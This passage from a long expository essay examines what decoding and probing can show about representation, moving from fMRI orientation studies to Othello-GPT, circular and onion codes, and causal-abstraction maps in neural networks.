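Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, tested the role of edges. They first simulated voxels that added up the responses to all orientations equally. These voxels should have had no preferred orientation, but the edges of the display gave them one. They then scanned volunteers who viewed stripes through a mask of either rings or wedges. A classifier trained and tested with the same mask did well. When it was trained with one mask and tested with the other, its accuracy fell below chance. When they shifted the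 orientation labels by 90 degrees, accuracy rose almost to the single-mask level. The classifier had mostly learned how the stripes interacted with the mask, and testing on held-out data with the same mask would not have revealed this.

In *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022) still found orientation preferences after allowing for edge effects. They analysed scans of eight people who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, and found that the preferences changed smoothly across V1. This supports a coarse map, since a chance surplus of columns would have produced a scattered pattern. However, in *Decoding of columnar-level organization across cortical depth using BOLD- and CBV-fMRI*, Haenelt, Chaimow and colleagues (2026) say that the spatial scale of the information classifiers use is still unknown, and that large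 blood vessels can also introduce biases.

V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum gives the right answer here, but partly for the wrong reason. This matters when researchers draw further conclusions from the decoding. For example, *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts* notes that others had used such results to argue that early visual cortex stores remembered orientations in a form similar to that of perceived ones.

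### Three replies

Ritchie and colleagues cite individual studies and reviews, many by the people who developed the methods, against the objection that no careful scientist believes the dictum. One review defines decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that other decoding studies make more modest claims. For instance, experimenters who decoded a remembered pattern from V1 concluded that V1 helps to maintain visual memories, which is a claim about what the area does.

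Another reply restricts the dictum to the area from which a property is most decodable. The motion results count against this, since motion was most decodable from V1. The restriction would also make poor decoding evidence that an area does *not* represent a property, and that inference is unsafe. Dubois and colleagues, whom Ritchie and colleagues cite, compared brain scans with recordings from single neurons in face-responsive areas of the macaque brain. In the most forward of these areas, single neurons strongly represented the identity of a face, but a classifier could not decode it from the scans.

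The most promising reply links decoding to behaviour. In *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out* (Williams, Dang and Kanwisher, 2007), volunteers judged the shapes of objects. The experimenters could decode shape category from both early visual areas and a later area, the lateral occipital complex (LOC). But only the LOC showed a stronger pattern when volunteers answered correctly than when they made a mistake. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence that information in the LOC may guide behaviour, while information in the early areas may not.

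They still think predicting behaviour is not enough. For example, V1 activity can predict whether someone sees a visual illusion even if V1 only influences the later areas that determine what the person reports. Information in a poor format can also correlate with the information the brain eventually uses.

### Linking the layout of states to behaviour

Ritchie and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, in which experimenters use a psychological model to predict behaviour from how the states are arranged, not just from whether a classifier can separate them. In one study they describe, volunteers rated the similarity of many pictures of animals and objects, and the experimenters compared these ratings with the distances between brain responses to the same pictures. In the brain areas where the two agreed, a single scale from less to more animal-like explained the arrangement best.

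Another version starts with a linear classifier. According to signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions, people decide faster when the evidence lies further from the boundary between two answers. If the brain uses a boundary like the classifier's, people should categorise an object faster when the brain activity it evokes lies further from that boundary. Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found this pattern in brain scans and in recordings of the brain's magnetic fields.

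This is better evidence than accuracy because it tests a specific claim about how the brain uses the layout. Majaj and colleagues' comparison between decoders and people on 64 recognition tests has a similar advantage. But the objection that Ritchie and colleagues raised against simpler links to behaviour still partly applies to the proposal. If an early area passes its layout on to a later one, distances in both areas could predict reaction times, even if only the later area feeds the decision. Ritchie and colleagues accept that the existing results do not settle what the brain represents.

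### Poorly formatted or unused

Ritchie and colleagues conclude that decoding cannot show that the brain uses information, or even that the information is usable. These are separate claims, since unused information can still be explicit. They don't count unused information as a representation, because they also require a representation to play a role in the system.

A readout that stops working when an irrelevant feature changes is evidence of poor format. In the experiment with ring and wedge masks, a readout with fixed weights on the voxels would confuse vertical with horizontal stripes whenever the mask changed, so the voxel pattern did not make orientation explicit across displays. This tells us little about V1 itself, because its individual neurons are tuned to orientation. Wang and colleagues' results support a similarly limited conclusion about motion.

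Williams and colleagues' results concern whether the shape information in early visual areas was used, not whether it was in a good format. They suggest that people's answers did not depend directly on that information, but they don't show that it was unused. The LOC depends on signals from earlier areas, and mistakes could arise in the processing between them. Similarly, the retina might look much the same on correct and incorrect trials, even though everything a person sees depends on it.

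### Brain scans and complete recordings

Some of these problems arise because a scan measures neural activity indirectly. A voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons through changes in blood oxygen, and no neuron receives voxels as input. A linear classifier trained on voxels may therefore succeed at a task no neuron could do, or fail at one a neuron could do easily, as with face identity. Recordings from single neurons avoid this problem but usually cover only a small sample of neurons.

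In an artificial network, experimenters can record every unit exactly. The probe then receives the same numbers as the next layer, so if it succeeds on suitable new inputs, a unit in that layer could also succeed with the right weights. Errors are also easier to interpret, because they can come only from the network's state or the probe's training. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that when a brain decoder is right only some of the time, it is often unclear whether the neurons' states overlap or the measurements are too noisy or incomplete.

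Even with complete recordings, a probe can still have too few training examples for its number of weights, or rely on a property that merely correlates with the intended one. It can also use information that the network ignores. Suppose a layer has two units, and the difference h₁ − h₂ gives the answer to some question. If every unit in the next layer gives h₁ and h₂ equal weights, that layer receives only multiples of their sum, not their difference. A linear probe of the first layer would still answer the question perfectly.

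## Codes that a linear probe misses, and the choice of label

A linear probe can decode information that a network ignores and miss information that the network uses. The misses are a problem for the view that explicitness requires linear decodability. In the best-known example, two studies of a network trained on a board game reached opposite conclusions about linearity because they trained their probes to predict different labels.

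### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network was given only the sequence of squares played, never the board or the rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A copy trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorised games don't explain the accuracy.

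Li and colleagues then trained probes to use a state of 512 numbers to label each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained copy. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with 25.4% on the untrained copy. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation of the board seemed to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

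Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the error rate at the best layer in each study.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
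| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The new labels suit the network because it predicts moves for both sides. Swapping the colour of every disc would turn black's legal moves into white's, so the network can use one set of rules for both players if it tracks whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

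| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| black | mine | black |
| black | yours | white |
| white | mine | white |
| white | yours | black |

A disc is white exactly when the answers to "Is black to move?" and "Is this disc mine?" differ. Colour is therefore the exclusive-or of those two answers, and no weighted sum of them can compute it.

Nanda checks this explanation in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. A linear probe trained only on positions where the same player was about to move predicted the colours almost perfectly. It also worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once Nanda reversed its predictions. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe had extracted the turn and the owner from the state and computed their exclusive-or itself.

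The linear probe's error rate on colours is also consistent with guessing the colour of each occupied square. About 53% of the squares were empty, and these are easy to identify because a square is occupied once its name appears in the list of moves. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong 23.5% of the time, which is between the two studies' figures for linear probes.

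*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear code for "mine" and "yours", even in a one-layer version of the network.

### Does the network use the board?

Both studies tested this by editing the state. Li and colleagues adjusted it until the nonlinear probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal predictions and missed legal moves. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

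Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the state at each layer, which reduced errors from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors.

The network therefore uses its record of the board, though probably not for every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the full board.

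Although Li and colleagues had described the code as nonlinear and as representing colour, their edits worked. On any given turn, changing a disc's colour also changes its owner, so the edits could have worked by changing the linear code for ownership. A successful intervention shows that the network uses the information, but not which description of the format is right.

By the linear criterion, ownership is explicit in these states but colour is not. That seems reasonable, since later layers need ownership to find legal moves and can do without colour. But colour is still easy to extract, because computing it takes only one exclusive-or.

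### Linear in which variable?

Whether a state encodes a variable linearly depends on which variable we choose. Nanda and colleagues give the example of gravitational force, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. Suppose a network that computes this force has a unit whose value is the squared distance. The unit is a nonlinear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance, which may be the more natural variable for the calculation.

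Angles show the same thing with exact numbers. Suppose a state represents a direction θ, equally likely to be anywhere from 0° to 360°, as

h₁ = cos θ  h₂ = sin θ

A linear readout recovers the sine and cosine of θ perfectly. If the experimenter asks for θ itself, the best linear readout explains only 6/π², or 61%, of its variance. One reason is that 1° and 359° have almost the same state but are far apart as numbers. If a state instead stores θ as a single number, a linear readout recovers θ perfectly but explains only 61% of the variance in the sine and none in the cosine.

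So a failed linear probe may mean only that the experimenter chose an unsuitable variable. But if experimenters may choose any variable they like, linearity becomes trivial, because every weighted sum of the units defines a linearly decodable variable. They therefore need a reason for the choice other than the probe's success. In Othello, the rules are the same for both players, which is one reason to label pieces "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attended to only one player's moves at a time, switching between odd and even moves as the turn changed, as a network would need to do to track "mine" and "yours".

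### Days on a circle

Language models provide a real example of a circular code. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular arrangements of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for modular addition, for example to work out which day comes four days after Friday.

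In an idealised version, the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle in a plane, 51.4° apart. No single direction puts them in order from Monday to Sunday with equal steps. But a linear probe can still identify each day. For Tuesday, it computes

score = h₁ cos θ_Tue + h₂ sin θ_Tue = cos(θ − θ_Tue)

The score is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for the other days, so a cut-off of 0.8 picks out Tuesday.

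A linear probe can also separate the weekend from the working week, because a straight line can cut off any run of neighbouring days. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. A line can produce 44 of the 128 ways to divide the seven days into a "yes" group and a "no" group. So a linear probe can decode the day from the circle, but not every fact about the day.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this code linear, because they disagree about whether a linear feature may occupy a plane or must have a single direction. Lee and colleagues count the code as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes such features as multi-dimensional but linear. The second description is more useful for the question of readout, since a weighted sum can identify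 the day.

A circle is also a convenient format for calendar arithmetic. "Two days later" is a rotation of 102.9°, which takes only weighted sums of h₁ and h₂, and Saturday turns into Monday automatically. If the days were numbers from 0 to 6, the system would also have to subtract 7 whenever the total passed 6. When the number of days to add is itself part of the input, the circular format needs products as well:

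cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

So even with a convenient format, the system still has nonlinear work to do.

### Onion codes in recurrent networks

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a code that is harder to describe as linear. The paper studies gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time and update a single state. *Gates* control how much of the state each new token changes. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens, chosen from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. All the information about the sequence had to pass through the state at the end of the reading phase.

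Csordás and colleagues first expected each position in the sequence to have its own *subspace*, a separate set of directions in the space of states. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then swapped the coordinates for some positions with those from another sequence. If the positions had separate subspaces, the network should output the corresponding mixture of the two sequences. They also ran the same test on pairs of neighbouring tokens.

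Neither version worked on the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues noticed that the gates in these networks closed gradually over the sequence, so tokens at different positions entered the state at different scales. They called this an onion representation because a reader can peel off one layer to get at the next.

A decimal number works in a similar way. Suppose a one-number state stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 as

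3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72

A linear probe can apply a cut-off to tell whether the first digit is at least 4. It can't tell whether the second digit is 7, because the states that qualify lie in separate intervals, such as 0.70–0.79 and 1.70–1.79. A reader that can round down can easily recover the digits in order. Given 3.72, it subtracts the 3, multiplies the remaining 0.72 by ten, subtracts the 7, and continues. In the real networks, each token contributes a vector instead of a digit.

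To test the onion hypothesis, the researchers learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace symbol A with symbol B, they added the difference between the two vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the right output.

| Numbers in the state | Sequences repeated correctly | Separate subspaces, single tokens | Separate subspaces, token pairs | Onion code |
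|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The networks use this code, since editing it changes the tokens they output. The largest networks have enough room to give each position its own subspace, and the onion edits work on them too. Finding no separate subspaces differs somewhat from a failed linear probe, because a probe only has to read one token, while the intervention has to change that token without disturbing the others.

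Whether the tokens are explicit depends on the reader. For a reader limited to one weighted sum, the tokens in the inner layers of the onion are probably implicit. But the network has to produce the tokens one at a time, in order, so it never needs to read them all at once. On Kirsh's graded measure, the next token to be repeated could be highly explicit for this network and later ones less so, a difference that a strict linear criterion misses.

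### Spirals in language models

More recent studies have found other curved arrangements in language models. Lee and colleagues list two spiral codes reported in 2025. Kantamneni and Tegmark found one in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B for the numbers in two-digit addition problems, and Lei and Cooper found one in Llama 3 70B for the periodic table.

A spiral can combine a linear code with a circular one. For example, suppose a state represents a whole number n as

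h₁ = n  h₂ = cos(36° × n)  h₃ = sin(36° × n)

The first number gives the size of n. The other two go around a circle once every ten steps, so together they give the last digit of n. Although the states lie on a curve, a weighted sum can recover n or identify any particular last digit. So a curved arrangement alone doesn't show that a linear probe can't read a property.

Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a nonlinear code for a variable with a demonstrated causal role in a large language model trained on ordinary text. This favours starting with linear methods. However, researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which would probably miss such a code.

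### Computing with encrypted numbers

Encryption is a more extreme case because a system can calculate with information it cannot read. A toy version of RSA encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, the remainder of 64. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. Encrypting the true product, 2 × 4 = 8, also gives 17, the remainder of 8³ = 512, so the system has computed the encrypted product without decrypting either number.

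Anyone can break this code by trying every number up to 32, but nobody knows an efficient way to break it when the key is hundreds of digits long. Cryptographers have also designed fully homomorphic encryption schemes, which allow both addition and multiplication. In principle, a system could use one to carry out a long calculation on encrypted states and decrypt only the result.

A system like this would use its intermediate states, and changing one would change the answer. Yet no linear probe or practical nonlinear probe could read the numbers, and neither could the parts of the system that do the arithmetic, so the numbers are not explicit in any ordinary sense. The format still lets the system multiply two encrypted numbers in a single step, but finding out which is larger may require breaking the code. A format can therefore suit a system's calculations without making the information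 readable.

This is a designed example, not a finding about trained networks, but it shows that a system may use information even when a powerful probe fails to recover it.

### What an unrestricted map can find

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, the paper on causal abstraction, shows what researchers would lose if they responded to Othello-GPT and the onion codes by no longer restricting their methods to linear maps.

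One of the paper's tasks presents two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. To test whether a network works this way, experimenters learn a reversible map from its state to a new set of coordinates, some of which stand for "the first pair matches". They replace those coordinates with values from a different input, map the result back into a state, and run the rest of the network. The network fits the algorithm well if its output changes as the algorithm predicts.

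The paper's proof that a perfect map exists for any algorithm that solves the task relies on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
2. Different inputs always give different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

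The result depends largely on the second assumption, that each state identifies its input. This lets the map in effect look up the input, calculate the algorithm's variables from it, and write them into the new coordinates. After the experimenter changes a variable, the map can return a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires, because the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. This has the same problem as recoverability, since the network need not have calculated the variable.

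The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In the four-object task, nonlinear maps reached over 80% intervention accuracy on a small network with random weights. On the trained network, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier layers, but nonlinear maps were almost perfect at every layer. The choice of map therefore changed the conclusion about where the network held the variables.

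The other main task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The researchers tested Pythia language models of four sizes. Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers worked almost perfectly on it throughout training. Linear maps improved roughly in line with the model's own performance.

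*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* concludes that researchers have to choose between linear maps, which may miss nonlinear codes, and unrestricted maps, which succeed so easily that their success provides almost no evidence about the network.

### Which restriction?

One solution is to restrict the map to operations the system itself performs, much as the architectural bottleneck principle does for probes. Geiger and colleagues suggest looking for codes native to how the system works, and think this may partly motivate linear maps. Nanda and colleagues similarly suggest that linear codes may arise because each neuron can easily extract its own selection of features by matrix multiplication. These are good reasons to try linear maps first, but they don't rule out nonlinear ones. A GRU's gates multiply numbers and can change their scale, so an onion code is native to a GRU, and a transformer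 block can compute an exclusive-or. Applied consistently, this restriction would allow different maps for different systems.

Another option is to prefer simple maps. This would count against the eight-layer map in the Pythia experiments, which is a substantial network and may well be performing the computation that the experimenter credits to the model. But a preference for simplicity can also favour a nonlinear description. The onion code is simple, with one vector per symbol and one scale per position, and in the smallest GRUs it succeeds where a learned rotation of the whole state fails. There is also no agreement on how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, a problem that also affected the earlier debate about probes.

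Geiger and colleagues care most about generalisation. They accept that even a very complicated map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets the experimenter control the network's output. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. For instance, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the natural algorithm, they should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

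The Pythia experiments support this requirement. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from training. An ordinary held-out test would have missed this failure. Geiger and colleagues also argue that the nonlinear maps were strikingly hard to learn, but this holds for only one of the three algorithms for the four-object task, for which accuracy stayed near 50%. The maps for the other two were easy enough to learn that the difficulty of learning them does little to rule out false matches.

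Requiring a map to generalise to new cases doesn't single out linear maps either, because a linear map can fail this test and a nonlinear one can pass if it describes the system's code correctly. The onion interventions, for example, worked on sequences outside their training data. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

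All of these proposals justify some restriction, but none shows that it must be linearity. The best evidence for linear maps is that their accuracy rose as the Pythia model learned the task, while the most powerful maps did equally well before and after. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* acknowledges that this makes the linear account attractive, but does not succeed in turning the intuition into a formal argument. It also reports that linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Requiring linearity would also have misled researchers about the smallest GRUs, where linear interventions on single tokens never worked although the network repeated 95% of sequences correctly.
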